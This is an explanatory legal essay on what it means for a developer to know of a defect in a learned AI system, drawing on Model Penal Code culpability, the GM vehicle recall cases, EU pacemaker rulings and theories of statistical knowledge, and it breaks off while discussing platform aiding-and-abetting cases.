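# What counts as knowing about a defect in a statistically learned system

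## What do "knowing", "defect" and "learned system" mean?

Many legal rules about dangerous products depend on what the company knew. A prosecutor may have to prove that managers knew a product would hurt people. Juries can punish a company that consciously disregarded safety by awarding punitive damages, which are added to compensation. Regulators expect a report once a company has information pointing to a defect. Lawyers developed these rules for products like brakes, drugs and exhaust fans. An engineer can usually find and describe the defect in such a product, and a court can ask when someone did.

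The rules suit learned systems less well. A learned system is software, such as a chatbot or driving software, whose behaviour comes from fitting a model to data rather than from instructions a programmer wrote. Its developer, meaning the company that trains it and releases it or puts it to use, usually knows that it will go wrong in some small share of uses. The developer may not know which uses, how often, or with what result. Whether that counts as knowing about a defect depends on what lawyers mean by "know" and "defect", and on how learned systems fail.

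### Four mental states

American lawyers call the mental state that a crime requires its mens rea. The usual starting point is the *Model Penal Code*, a statute that the American Law Institute drafted for state legislatures to copy. Open Casebook's *MPC culpability definitions* explains that the Code was meant to replace vague older words such as "wickedly" with four defined terms. New Jersey enacted all four, in the part of its Revised Statutes headed *General requirements of culpability* (2022).

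Suppose the owner of a delivery firm sends out a truck with bad brakes, and it hits someone. Under the Model Penal Code, the owner acted purposely if the aim was to hit someone, and knowingly if aware that a collision was "practically certain". The owner acted recklessly if they saw a "substantial and unjustifiable risk" and went ahead anyway, in a gross departure from how a law-abiding person would behave. The owner acted negligently if they were unaware of the risk but should have seen it, and missing it was a gross departure from reasonable care. These mental states run from most to least blameworthy, and proof of a worse one satisfies a requirement for a milder one. Where a criminal statute does not specify a mental state, the Code requires at least recklessness.

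"Practically certain" is the test for results, such as a collision. For existing facts, such as worn brake pads, section 2.02(7) of the Code sets a lower bar. A person knows a fact if aware of "a high probability of its existence", unless the person actually believes that the fact does not exist. An owner who accepts a mechanic's word that the pads have very probably worn through therefore knows it, though nobody has taken off a wheel. An owner who honestly thinks the mechanic mixed up two trucks does not know, however foolish the belief. (A related doctrine, willful blindness, deals with people who avoid confirming what they suspect.)

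The difference between the two tests matters for software. A failure mode is a describable kind of harmful or wrong behaviour, and its existence is a fact about the learned system. A developer who thinks the failure mode very probably exists therefore knows of it in the Code's sense. But the developer knowingly causes an injury only if they are practically certain that an injury will result. Whether it is enough to be certain that somebody, somewhere, will get hurt is a separate question, the problem of statistical knowledge.

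The knower is always a person or a company. Ayres and Balkin (2024), in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, argue that AI programs lack intentions and that responsibility belongs to the people and organisations that build and use them. They also propose that, where a human actor's liability would depend on purpose, knowledge or recklessness, the law should judge the use of an AI program by whether its designers and operators behaved reasonably. If courts and legislatures adopted this, proof of what a developer actually knew would matter much less, but plenty of existing law still depends on such proof.

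### Actual and constructive knowledge

In *Intel Corporation Investment Policy Committee v. Sulyma* (2020), the U.S. Supreme Court decided what "actual knowledge" means in a federal pensions statute. Christopher Sulyma, a former Intel employee, sued the managers of the company's retirement plans over investments in hedge funds and private equity. Under the statute, he had three years to sue from the day he actually knew of the alleged breach. The managers produced records showing that he had repeatedly visited the website that hosted the relevant disclosures, but he testified that he did not remember reviewing them. The Court held unanimously that a person who receives a document does not necessarily know its contents. To have actual knowledge, the person must have become aware of the information, "however close at hand the fact might be". By contrast, the law attributes constructive knowledge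 to someone who failed to learn what a reasonably diligent person would have learned.

The case concerned a plaintiff's deadline, but the Court took its definition from ordinary and legal dictionaries, so it carries over fairly easily to cases about a manufacturer's guilt. A developer may store millions of conversations, some of which record a failure that no employee has read about. Under the Court's definition, those files alone do not give the company actual knowledge of the failure. They may still help to prove that someone there knew, since the Court also said that circumstantial evidence can show what a person actually knew, even if an executive denies it.

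Liability depends heavily on which kind of knowledge a rule requires. If a crime requires knowledge, it is not enough to prove that a careful company would have found the defect, because that supports a finding of negligence at most.

Punitive damages also require a conscious state of mind. Under California's *Civil Code section 3294*, a plaintiff can recover them for "malice", which includes despicable conduct carried on with "willful and conscious disregard" of other people's safety, even if the defendant did not intend to hurt anyone. If the defendant is a corporation, an officer, director or managing agent must have been personally involved, for instance by consciously disregarding the danger or authorising the conduct. In *Taylor v. Superior Court* (1979), the California Supreme Court ruled that drunk driving can amount to malice if the driver consciously disregards its "probable dangerous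 consequences", and the commentary in *California Civil Jury Instructions (CACI)* (2017) describes malice in much the same way. The consequences need only be probable rather than "practically certain", but the defendant must actually be aware of them.

A manufacturer can be liable for failing to warn of a risk even if it had only constructive knowledge of it. *CACI No. 1205. Strict Liability* (2025), a jury instruction from the Judicial Council of California, covers risks that the manufacturer knew of or that were "knowable" from generally accepted science when the product was made or sold. Courts hold the manufacturer to the knowledge of an expert in the field who keeps up with new discoveries, regardless of what it actually knew. It can defend itself by showing that nobody could have known of the risk at the time, which was the issue before the California Supreme Court in *Anderson v. Owens-Corning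 Fiberglas Corp* (1991).

Makers, importers, distributors and retailers of consumer products in the United States must report at once when they obtain information that "reasonably supports the conclusion" that a product has a defect which could create a substantial hazard. Under the rules of the Consumer Product Safety Commission (2019), firms should not wait for certainty, and the first information about a potential hazard may trigger the duty. The agency also assumes that a firm knows whatever a reasonably quick investigation of its complaints would have found. In a criminal trial, "knowing" can mean actual awareness. In the statute's section on civil penalties, it also covers what a reasonable person in the firm's position would have known (Consumer Product Safety Commission, 2013), which is much closer to carelessness.

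### Three kinds of defect

A product can be dangerous without being defective. A kitchen knife can injure someone badly, but the Consumer Product Safety Commission does not count its sharpness as a defect, because a blunt knife would be useless. American courts have widely adopted the three categories of defect in the *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability* (1998), the American Law Institute's summary of product liability law. CALI's *Product Liability Based on Dangerous or Defective Condition*, a chapter of a legal textbook, reprints the text.

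A product has a manufacturing defect when it departs from its intended design, like a bolt from a bad batch. The seller is liable even if it took "all possible care", so liability doesn't depend on whether it knew about the defect. A product has a design defect when a reasonable alternative design would have reduced its "foreseeable risks" and leaving that design out makes the product not reasonably safe. Every unit may match the intended design and still be defective, because the flaw is in the design. A warning defect is defined the same way, with reasonable instructions or warnings in place of the alternative design.

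The word "foreseeable" brings only constructive knowledge into design and warning cases, so a plaintiff need not show that anyone at the company foresaw the risk. None of the three kinds of defect requires actual knowledge. A company can therefore owe full compensation without having had any. Actual knowledge matters mainly for consequences beyond compensation, such as punitive damages and prosecution.

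The details vary by state. Most states adopted section 402A of the previous Restatement, a 1965 rule that made sellers liable for unreasonably dangerous defects however careful they had been and did not sort defects into kinds. Steenson (1998) writes in *A Comparative Analysis of Minnesota Products Liability Law* that a plaintiff in Minnesota does not have to prove a feasible alternative design as part of the basic case for a design defect.

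Under European Union law, as Lerch describes it in *All Agents Created Equal?*, a product is defective when it lacks the safety that a person "is entitled to expect". Courts apply that standard objectively, by the expectations of the public the product is for. A producer has a defence if it can show that the state of science and technology at the time made the defect impossible to discover. The defence depends on what anybody could have discovered, so a producer's own lack of knowledge is no excuse. Lerch, writing while the EU's new product liability directive was still a proposal, found the defence still central to it.

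### How a learned system fails

In an ordinary product case, someone can eventually identify the defective part. Tiburicio Ledesma's new Ford pickup had done about 4,100 miles when its rear axle assembly came apart. Ledesma said this failure caused his crash, but Ford said it happened as a result of the crash. A jury awarded him $215,380. In a 2007 decision reprinted by CALI, the Supreme Court of Texas ordered a new trial because the trial judge had not asked the jury whether a part of the truck, in this case a u-bolt, deviated from Ford's specifications. In Texas, a malfunction alone does not generally prove a defect.

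A person can also point to a mistake in conventional software. Programmers of rule-based systems write rules of the form "if A, then B", and a reviewer can compare them with the specification, which describes what the program should do. Lerch explains that developers of learned systems instead choose a general structure and let a training process set its parameters, the numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output. One of Lerch's examples is driving software that learns to steer, plan and detect lanes from data that a human driver can supply, without anyone having to write a rule about red lights.

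The result is an approximation. No one can show that it is right for every input without trying them all, which is impossible for traffic or conversation. Every copy of a given version has the same parameters, so there is no bad batch to withdraw. A bug in conventional code is also in every copy and may also appear only with certain inputs, but once a programmer has reproduced it, they can normally find the faulty line and fix it. A learned system may handle a question well and fail when it is reworded. Chatbots also generally choose their words partly at random, so a chatbot can fail on a question once and then answer it correctly. Engineers who look inside for the reason often find only a very large set of numbers, the "black box problem" in Lerch's account.

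That is awkward under the Texas rule, but not every definition of a defect requires a cause. The Consumer Product Safety Commission gives the example of a garage exhaust fan that is advertised as switching on when carbon monoxide reaches a dangerous level, but doesn't, and no one knows why. The fan is still defective, because people rely on it to clear the fumes. A chatbot's harmful reply looks more like the fan than like the u-bolt. This fits with Ayres and Balkin, who liken a language model that accuses a real person of invented crimes to a badly designed product rather than a careless journalist. But unlike the fan, which fails at its only job, a learned system can do its job nearly every time.

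### A chatbot that fails once in a million conversations

A hypothetical chatbot has one harmful failure mode. In 1 of every 1,000,000 conversations, it gives a dangerously high dose for a common medicine. That share is its failure rate. Before release, the developer ran an internal evaluation, a test of its own system, on 10,000 conversations. A test of that size would contain 0.01 such failures on average, so the developer very probably saw none. People now hold 100 million conversations with the chatbot every day, and about 100 of them contain the failure. Some of the users who receive the wrong dose will notice the mistake or ignore the advice, and others may take it.

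The developer of this chatbot could know four different things. It almost certainly knows that some failure exists, because it knows that learned systems only approximate what their makers want. The rules can hardly be about knowledge this general. If they were, every developer would be knowingly selling a defective product from the first day, and such knowledge would give users nothing to watch out for.

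The developer might also know that this failure mode exists, meaning that the chatbot sometimes overstates doses. A single transcript from a tester or a complaint could be enough. Under section 2.02(7) of the *Model Penal Code*, it could also be enough that the developer is aware the problem is highly probable, for example because an earlier version had it and nobody tried to fix it.

Knowing the failure rate is harder, because the developer needs a count of failures and a count of conversations rather than a single transcript. With that rate and a usage figure, the developer can estimate how many people get a wrong dose each day. That number bears on whether the risk is "substantial", as recklessness requires, and on how much a redesign would be worth.

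Finally, the developer might know that a particular user is being harmed because they read the wrong dose in a conversation and took it. The developer could learn this from a parent's email about one child and still not know the rate. It could also know the rate precisely without being able to identify any of the hundred users affected that day.

Judges and legislators do not always say which of these they mean. In Sulyma's case, the U.S. Supreme Court decided only what it takes to know something, and noted in a footnote that what exactly a plaintiff must know was a separate question not before it. The wording of the product rules gives some guidance. The Judicial Council of California framed its warning instruction around particular "potential risks", which points to the failure mode. Reports to the Consumer Product Safety Commission begin with a defect, but a firm must then consider how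 many products are out there and how likely and serious an injury is, so the rate also matters. The agency accepts that firms seldom know these things when a defect first appears, and urges them to report if in doubt. A crime of knowingly causing injury concerns the injury itself, so it may matter a great deal that the developer cannot say who is getting hurt.

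## At what failure rate does a learned system have a defect?

A developer cannot know of a defect until something counts as one. For a product that nearly always works, someone has to decide how many failures amount to a defect. American courts have addressed this mostly in car recall cases. Under the National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act of 1966, a manufacturer that learns of a safety-related defect must notify owners, and since 1974 it has also had to fix most such defects for free. The statute's definition is circular, since a defect "includes any defect in performance, construction, components, or materials". Judges worked out much of the word's meaning in four disputes between the government and General Motors (GM). In each one the government relied on a record of failures, though none concerned software.

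### Broken truck wheels

The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, first interpreted these provisions in *United States of America v. General Motors Corporation* (1975), usually called *Wheels*. GM had fitted about 200,000 pickup trucks from the 1960 to 1965 model years with optional three-piece wheels, some of which broke. After the consumer advocate Ralph Nader wrote to the road safety regulator about an accident in 1968, GM reported 53 failures from its records and blamed owners for overloading their trucks. It offered to replace the wheels on trucks that carried campers or other special bodies. In 1970, the regulator ordered GM to notify the remaining owners that their wheels were defective. GM refused, and the government sued.

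The government's main evidence was the number of wheel failures. It collected affidavits (sworn statements) from 160 owners, who reported 436 failures in total. A statistician estimated that contacting every owner the government knew had reported a failure would have produced 707 affidavits reporting 1,503 failures. The trial judge decided that so many failures amounted to a defect, whatever their cause, and granted summary judgment (a ruling without a trial when nobody disputes the important facts).

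On appeal, GM argued that only failures of vehicles loaded within the weight limits in the owner's manual should count. The D.C. Circuit disagreed, because Congress cared about how vehicles perform when ordinary people use them, and GM's lawyer had said that "everybody knows that trucks are overloaded on occasion". The court held that a vehicle or part is defective when it has "a significant number of failures in normal operation", which includes misuse that the manufacturer could reasonably foresee. Failures from ordinary wear do not count, so a tyre that goes bald after years of driving is not defective.

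The court gave no figure for a "significant" number of failures, but explained in a footnote that it meant more than a trivial number and would not normally be a substantial percentage of the parts produced. Judges should consider the part's failure rate, the failure rates of comparable parts, and how important the part is to safety. GM had installed 810,000 of the wheels, so the projected 1,503 failures come to about 1 for every 540 wheels.

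Because the statute covers defects "in performance", a record of failures can be enough to prove a defect, and the government did not need to show what in the metal or the manufacturing made the wheels break. If a part should last as long as the truck, a significant number of failures creates a presumption that it failed in normal use. The manufacturer then has to prove that owners abused their trucks in ways it could not have foreseen.

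The court still reversed the summary judgment, because the trial judge had refused to consider GM's defence of unforeseeable abuse, which some of the government's own affidavits supported. One owner's truck and load together weighed 9,700 pounds, while GM's ratings for trucks with these wheels ran from 5,500 to 6,700. But a plate on every truck gave the maximum as 7,500 pounds. The court left it to a trial to decide how much overloading GM should have expected.

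### How few injuries are enough

A recall also requires that the defect create an "unreasonable risk" of accidents or injuries. The D.C. Circuit's *United States v. General Motors Corporation* (1977), known as *Pitman Arms*, concerned a steering part in 1959 and 1960 Cadillacs. GM had sold six times as many replacements for those cars as for cars from neighbouring model years. GM's expert predicted that failures in the roughly 40,000 cars still on the road would cause two more injuries, with a less than 1% chance of a death. The court still found the risk unreasonable because a driver loses control of the car when the part breaks.

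The D.C. Circuit went further in *United States of America v. General Motors Corporation* (1977), or *Carburetors*. Some workers had fitted fuel plugs badly, and when a plug came loose, petrol could spill and catch fire. The record contained at least 665 reported fires. GM conceded the defect but forecast no more than three further injuries. The court said that even an "exceedingly small" number was "unreasonably large" when some of the cars were certain to catch fire. The regulator had earlier relied on a GM forecast that proved badly wrong when it decided not to order a notification. The court said GM would have to notify owners even if its new forecast was accurate.

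These carburettors had never met GM's own assembly standards, and the court stressed that it was not requiring GM to build perfect cars. A learned system that gives a wrong answer is usually running as its developer released it, so *Carburetors* is weaker support for treating a rare wrong answer as a defect.

### Why 4,000 complaints did not prove a defect

GM sold about 1.1 million of its front-wheel-drive 1980 X-cars. By February 1985, the regulator had classified more than 4,000 complaints as probable cases of the rear wheels locking too early under braking, which can make a car spin. Over 300 of the complaints it had when the trial began reported injuries or deaths. In *United States v. General Motors Corp* (1987), a judge of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia found no defect after 113 days of trial. The D.C. Circuit affirmed his decision in *United States v. General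 Motors Corporation* (1988).

Unlike a broken wheel, a skid by itself is little evidence of a defect. A sound car will also skid if the driver brakes too hard for the road, and 82.5% of the reported skids happened on wet, snowy or icy roads. The government had to show that X-cars skidded when a car without a defect would not have. Drivers could describe their own skids, but they could not judge whether a sound car would have skidded too.

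The government also argued that X-cars drew far more complaints than other cars. But in January 1983, the regulator gave television networks a film of an X-car spinning out of control, and an estimated 53 million people saw it. GM and the regulator received more reports of skidding in the next two weeks than in the previous three and a half years. Among the complaints that the regulator sampled and counted as consistent with rear-wheel lock-up, 91% mentioned the publicity. Before the broadcast, the 611,651 X-cars in versions not covered by two recalls had drawn only 124 complaints, or about 1 for every 4,900 cars. Thirteen other models had similar or higher complaint rates. This comparison favored GM because it left out the recalled versions, which had drawn most of the early complaints.

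The tests of peer vehicles weakened the government's case the most. The two sides tested 302 X-cars and 528 cars of other models. In the regulator's own tests on high-traction asphalt, the rear wheels locked first on 35% of the current X-cars and 92% of the peers. No test reproduced the incidents that drivers had described, and the government's engineers never found a cause. The D.C. Circuit said that they did not have to find one, but that the trial judge could consider the lack of an explanation.

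Because the government had not proved a defect, it no longer mattered what GM had known. GM's test drivers had reported lock-ups before the cars went on sale, and a senior vice-president had written, "How could we miss something so obvious?!!" The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia said that such documents might have been convincing evidence of knowledge if a defect had been proved. Without that proof, they showed only that engineers were still arguing about how brakes should work. The same judge had ruled in 1983 that it is enough if a manufacturer should have recognised a defect, but that standard also requires that a defect exist.

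Some failures of learned systems resemble the broken wheel. If a chatbot recommends ten times the safe dose of a medicine, anyone who knows the right dose can see the error in the transcript. A collision between a driverless car and a cyclist may be more like a skid. The cyclist, the road or another driver could have caused it, so a developer has good reason to compare the car's record with those of other cars.

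### A known cause or a record of failures

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA, 2016) applied these cases to software in its Enforcement Guidance Bulletin 2016-02. It treats vehicle software, including self-driving systems, as equipment that can have a defect. When engineers know the root cause of a hazard in software, NHTSA considers it a defect "regardless of whether there have been any actual performance failures". When nobody knows the cause, the agency relies on the performance record, considering the factors from *Wheels* as well as the severity of the harm, and comparing the vehicle with its peers where appropriate.

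Suppose a programmer finds a line of code that will switch off a car's brakes on the next 29 February. Under the bulletin, the car already has a defect, although every car with that code has braked properly so far. That seems sensible, but the bulletin is guidance and isn't legally binding. NHTSA cites *Wheels* and *Carburetors* for the distinction, but in both cases the parts had already failed hundreds of times.

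A developer's knowledge of a failure in a learned system can fall between knowing its cause and knowing only how often it occurs. For example, the developer of the chatbot that overstates a dose once in a million conversations might trace the problem to one kind of question. When a parent gives a child's weight in pounds and asks for a dose in millilitres, the answer is too high about a third of the time. Such questions come up in 3 of every million conversations, which accounts for the overall rate. The developer can then reproduce the failure at will but does not know what happens inside the network to produce it.

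NHTSA's bulletin does not define "root cause." The point of acting on a known cause is that engineers can predict the failure without waiting for victims, and a developer who can trigger the failure with an ordinary question can make the same prediction. If "root cause" means an account of what goes wrong inside the network, the developer does not have one, and the chatbot has no defect until enough users have received wrong doses. But engineers rarely trace a cause all the way back. In *Carburetors*, it was enough that workers had fitted the plugs badly, and nobody had to explain why.

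Judge Leventhal, who wrote the *Wheels* opinion, gave a more useful standard in his partial dissent in *Pitman Arms*. He distinguished the occasional "lemon" from a systematic defect. An unusually high failure rate on the road could be evidence of a systematic defect, as could tests showing that failure is likely "under normally encountered circumstances". NHTSA's bulletin quotes from this passage without mentioning that it comes from a dissent, though the majority said it agreed with much of his opinion.

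By Leventhal's standard, the chatbot has a defect by the time the developer reproduces the failure, because parents do ask such questions. If testers could produce the wrong dose only with a page of meaningless characters or after hours of prompting, that would show that the network can fail, but not that it is likely to fail in normal use. The performance record would then be the better guide. Even when an ordinary question produces the failure, a developer that does not know the cause cannot be sure how far the problem extends. The chatbot may also get doses wrong for weights in kilograms, or for another medicine.

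### Pacemakers that might fail

Under European law, a product can be defective even if it has not failed and may never fail. *EU court rules Boston Scientific must pay pacemaker replacement surgery* (Reuters, 2015) reports that the company's German arm told doctors in 2005 that a seal in some pacemakers might gradually degrade and run the battery down early, and recommended that they consider replacing the devices. The case also covered implanted defibrillators. The law firm Michelmores reports that the chance of failure was 17 to 20 times higher than normal. Health insurers sued for the cost of the replacement operations, although nobody had proved that any particular patient's device was faulty.

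In 2015, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that if products in the same group have a potential defect, a court may classify all of them as defective without proof about each one, according to EU Law Radar's summary. The cost of surgery to replace a suspect pacemaker then counts as damage that the producer must pay for. The Court was interpreting the 1985 Product Liability Directive, which a newer directive is replacing. It based its reasoning on the "abnormal potential for damage" of devices on which vulnerable patients depend. Lonardo notes on a King's College London blog that the Court did not specify what "abnormal" means.

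Lawyers disagree about how far the ruling goes. The barrister West (2015), in *Defective Products*, reads it as covering only products with peculiar functions, vulnerable users and an abnormally high potential for damage. The law firm Hunton complains that the Court's broad wording suggests the ruling applies to all products. On West's reading, the ruling probably doesn't cover a chatbot for the general public, but it might cover one that a hospital gives patients to manage their medicines.

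Under the ruling, patients did not have to find out whether their own pacemaker had a bad seal. Chatbot users do not have that problem, because every copy of a chatbot is the same. But the Court also accepted that a raised probability of failure can itself make a product defective, which could matter a great deal for software that fails only occasionally.

### Three tests of the same chatbot

The American test for a design defect depends on whether a reasonable alternative design was available, rather than on a failure rate. For the chatbot, the alternative might be a filter that checks each dose against a medical reference before the user sees it. The plaintiff would not have to explain the network's error, because the filter can catch a wrong dose whatever caused it.

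The filter might stop 90 of the roughly 100 wrong doses that the chatbot gives each day, but also block 1,000 correct answers, some of them to parents who need one quickly. A court would have to weigh the overdoses prevented against the questions left unanswered. The X-Cars judge weighed a similar trade-off in deciding whether the risk was unreasonable. Adjusting the brakes so that the front wheels always locked first would have made spins less likely. But on a slippery road at 30 miles per hour, an X-car needed 84 feet to stop with its front wheels locked, compared with 67 feet with its rear wheels locked.

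The recall statute does not cover chatbots, but a court could borrow the reasoning in *Wheels*. The two failure rates are not directly comparable, because the wheels' rate of one in 540 covers years of driving and the chatbot's rate of one in a million covers a single conversation. If each of the 200,000 trucks drove 50,000 miles in trips of ten miles, they made a billion trips, and 1,503 failures would be about one in 670,000 trips. On these assumptions, the wheels were nearly as reliable per use as the chatbot. The D.C. Circuit had no doubt that the government had shown a significant number of failures, and the chatbot would reach 1,503 wrong doses in about 15 days.

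How the three tests come out depends on what rival chatbots do and whether anyone knows a fix:

| Test | Rivals fail as often, and nobody knows a fix | Rivals fail as often, but a good filter exists | Rivals fail 20 times less often |
|---|---|---|---|
| Significant number of failures in normal operation | Probably a defect | Probably a defect | Defect |
| Abnormal potential for damage | Probably no defect | Probably no defect | Defect, if the ruling covers chatbots |
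| Reasonable alternative design | No defect | Defect, if the filter's benefits outweigh its costs | Probably a defect, if the developer could have used the rivals' design |

The tests diverge most when the whole industry has the same problem. Under *Wheels*, the failure rates of comparable products are only one factor, so every chatbot on the market could be defective at once. The developer's best reply would be the court's own remark that manufacturers do not have to build vehicles that "never fail". *X-Cars* would help the developer less, because the judges in that case compared the car with its peers to work out whether it had caused the skids at all, and nobody doubts that the chatbot produced the wrong dose.

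If "abnormal" means worse than similar products, a failure that all chatbots share is normal, however many people it hurts. A European court could avoid that result by applying the directive's general standard, the safety that the public is entitled to expect. People may reasonably expect a chatbot not to recommend an overdose, even if all chatbots sometimes do.

### Being safer than people on average

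Developers of driving software often compare it with human drivers, and a chatbot's developer could likewise argue that tired parents misread medicine labels more often than its system gets a dose wrong. GM made a similar argument about the X-cars, but with other cars as the comparison. In federal and state accident data, the X-cars' accident rates were no worse than those of other cars, and usually better. The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia took this as support for its finding that there was no defect. The government objected that a rare brake problem would not show up in such data, because drivers cause far more accidents. On appeal, the D.C. Circuit called the government's arguments on this point "substantial" but did not decide them.

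Suppose a fleet of driverless cars has 1,000 serious crashes over a distance in which human drivers would have had 5,000. Twenty of the 1,000 happen because the software drives past stopped school buses. The fleet is five times safer than human drivers, and without those 20 crashes it would be 5.1 times safer. The overall crash rate is therefore very little help in deciding whether the school bus problem is a defect.

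In *Wheels*, the court looked at the wheels and did not consider whether the trucks were safer overall than other trucks. The alternative-design test mainly compares the product with a better version of it, so performing better than humans is not a defense if a reasonable fix was available. NHTSA wrote that its bulletin gives manufacturers no immunity when automated safety technology fails.

Average safety matters more when a court considers the remedy. The X-Cars judge reasoned that even a significant risk can be reasonable if the only remedies are ineffective, prohibitively expensive or bad for public safety. If the only way to protect children near school buses were to withdraw the whole fleet and have people drive instead, the developer would have a strong argument against a recall. But developers can often change one behaviour and leave the rest of the system running. For example, until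 the chatbot's developer has a better fix, it could have the chatbot refuse to calculate children's doses and refer parents to a pharmacist.

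## Is expecting some users to be harmed the same as knowingly harming them?

The developer of the chatbot that overstates doses can predict that it will give about 100 wrong doses tomorrow. Some parents will follow the advice, so the developer can be practically certain that a child will fall ill. The *Model Penal Code*'s test for knowingly causing a result does not require a person to know who the victim will be. Read literally, the test would mean that the developer knowingly injures people, and so does everyone who builds a skyscraper or runs a railway.

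The law professor Kenneth Simons distinguishes two kinds of knowledge in *Statistical Knowledge Deconstructed* (2012). Someone has statistical knowledge if they are aware that an activity will very probably harm somebody, without knowing whom or when. They have individualized knowledge if they are aware that a particular act will very probably harm a particular victim. Lawyers usually treat acting with individualized knowledge as far more culpable, and Simons defends that view, with an exception for the worst risks.

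### A driver and two tunnel builders

Suppose Clara, a driver in one of Simons's examples, drives carefully, and each trip carries a one-in-a-million chance that she will seriously injure someone. Nobody would blame her for driving to the shops. But a taxi company might make ten million trips, each as careful as Clara's, and its managers could then expect about ten serious injuries.

Under Simons's first principle of invariant culpability, if an act is acceptable once, repeating it is no more culpable merely because harm somewhere in the series is almost certain. Similarly, someone who speeds recklessly on a thousand nights has been reckless a thousand times and deserves more punishment than someone who did it once, but the repetition does not turn recklessness into knowledge.

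His second principle covers aggregated risk-exposures, where one decision puts many people at risk. Suppose Agatha and Bertha each build a tunnel, Agatha with 10 workers and Bertha with 10,000. They take the same precautions, and each worker has a one-in-1,000 chance of dying. Agatha will probably lose nobody, while Bertha should expect about ten deaths. If Agatha may go ahead, and Bertha's tunnel is as useful for its size, Bertha may go ahead too. Bertha could also easily avoid a rule that classed her as a knowing killer by dividing the work among 1,000 small contractors. Each contractor would probably lose nobody, but about ten workers would still die.

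### A trapped worker

Suppose Eleanor knows that a trapped worker is in the way when she orders the digging that crushes him. She continues because a rescue would delay the tunnel and cost millions. Bertha might reasonably have decided against spending the same millions on extra lighting that would have saved one life over the whole project. Eleanor cannot defend her decision by pointing to the cost, although one person dies in each case.

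Simons explains the difference with a principle of special stringency, which holds that knowingly imposing a concentrated risk of serious harm on one person or a few people is much harder to justify than spreading risk across many, even when the expected number of deaths is the same. One reason is that each of Bertha's workers could sensibly accept a small risk in return for wages, while the trapped man has nothing to gain from the digging. This applies even if Eleanor does not know his name.

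The American Law Institute reached a similar position in another volume of its *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, on liability for physical and emotional harm. Under section 1, a person intends a result if they want it or know that it is substantially certain to follow. Comment e limits when such knowledge counts as intent. A landowner who commissions a high-rise can confidently predict that some workers will be seriously hurt. A railway company can predict that its trains will injure people over the years, and a knife maker knows that some customers will cut themselves. In the Institute's view, none of them intends those injuries.

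The comment would apply the substantial-certainty test only where the defendant knows that the harm will fall on a particular victim, or on someone in a small group in a limited area. The test becomes less persuasive as the potential victims become harder to identify, the period longer and the chain of causes more complicated. The comment does not bind courts, but it fits the chatbot well, because the people who receive wrong doses are scattered around the world and the developer cannot say who they will be. A parent could still sue over a defective product or negligence, but would struggle to show that the developer injured the child intentionally.

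### From 1 million to 100 million conversations a day

When people held 1 million conversations a day with the chatbot, it gave about one wrong dose a day. At 100 million, it gives about 100. This growth alone does not make the developer more culpable under Simons's principles, because each user faces the same risk for the same benefit. It is hard to say whether running a chatbot is one act that exposes every user to the risk or a separate act for every reply, but the two principles give the same answer.

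But they hold only if nothing else changes, and growth can change what a precaution costs for each injury it prevents. Suppose engineers could remove the dose error for a one-off cost of $1 million. For a small developer with 1 million conversations a day, the fix would prevent 365 wrong doses in its first year, at about $2,700 each. For a large developer with 100 million, it would prevent 36,500, at about $27 each. If most wrong doses do no harm, the small developer might reasonably spend the money on a worse problem first, but the large developer would find that choice much harder to justify.

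With other precautions, the burden grows in proportion to the number of injuries prevented. At the smaller scale, a filter that checks each dose would stop a hundredth as many wrong doses and block a hundredth as many correct answers, so the trade-off would not change. Most precautions in tunnel building are of this second kind, because a longer tunnel needs more supports and lamps. A developer, however, can write a software fix once for every user. Scale therefore matters more for the chatbot than for Bertha's tunnel, because a fix costs less per injury prevented when there are more users, not because harm becomes certain.

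### Statistical people and a time bomb

Lisa Heinzerling, a law professor who writes about environmental regulation, objects to giving unidentified victims less protection. In *The Rights of Statistical People* (2000), she criticises the way regulators put a price on "statistical" lives, those of people whom pollution will kill but whom nobody can yet name. The victims will be real people, and not knowing who they are is a poor reason to weaken their claim not to be killed.

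Similarly, suppose someone hides a time bomb in a railway station to destroy the building for the insurance money. The bomber does not want to hurt anyone but knows that the blast will kill one of the 10,000 people who pass through that day. Each traveller's risk is only one in 10,000, a tenth of the risk to each of Bertha's workers. Nobody would excuse the bomber for being unable to name the victim, or because the risk is spread across so many people.

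Simons accepts that a person with only statistical knowledge can be as culpable as one with individualized knowledge if the risk is extremely unjustifiable. The bomber's risk is harder to justify than Bertha's because travellers get nothing in exchange for the danger, while her project gives the public a tunnel. Similarly, under section 210.2 of the American *Model Penal Code*, a reckless killing is murder if the circumstances show extreme indifference to the value of human life, so a prosecutor does not have to prove that the killer knew anyone would die.

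With this exception, much depends on whether the risk was justified, which is a large concession to Heinzerling. But her argument cannot mean that an activity is wrong whenever deaths are forecast, because then a city could not run ambulances. Her argument is strongest where the people at risk get little of the benefit. Bertha's workers agreed to the job and were paid for it, whereas a child who swallows the wrong dose never chose to use a chatbot. The child may, however, have benefited from correct advice on other nights.

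### When a forecast supports punishment

A developer's own forecast of 100 wrong doses a day is good evidence that the developer was aware of the risk, as recklessness requires. The forecast does not show whether taking the risk was justified.

The American Law Institute, in section 2 of the same *Restatement* volume, calls a person reckless if they know of a risk, or know facts that make it obvious, and fail to take a precaution whose burden is so slight compared with the danger that the failure shows indifference. The developer that leaves the $27 fix undone for a year could easily meet this description. If nobody knows how to fix the error, and withdrawing the chatbot would deprive many other users of good medical advice, the same forecast is weaker evidence of recklessness. The plaintiff might still argue that a warning would have cost almost nothing.

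For punitive damages in California, the defendant must have been aware that dangerous consequences were probable. A wrong dose is very improbable in any one conversation but almost certain across a day's conversations. The developer will want the court to consider a single conversation, while the plaintiff will want it to consider the whole product. The plaintiff has the better argument, because the decision to leave the error in place applied to all the conversations. Otherwise, a company could treat any danger as improbable by spreading it across enough customers.

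But even if harm was probable in that sense, the plaintiff still has to prove willful disregard. A developer that forecast the harm, looked hard for a fix and warned users in the meantime did not disregard the danger. Jurors may be less forgiving of a company that put a price on the injuries and decided to accept them, as the verdicts over Ford's Pinto and GM's Malibu suggest.

### Customers who do wrong

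Companies also know that some customers will use their products to hurt other people. The U.S. Supreme Court has considered this kind of general knowledge in two recent cases, and the companies won both.

The first case began after ISIS attacked the Reina nightclub in Istanbul in 2017. Relatives of Nawras Alassaf, who died there, sued Twitter and other platforms for aiding and abetting terrorism. They argued that the companies knew ISIS was using their services and did too little to stop it. The Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, let the lawsuit go ahead. According to the Knight Institute, which joined a brief in the case, the court held that a platform could be liable if it had "generalized knowledge" that a terrorist group was using it.

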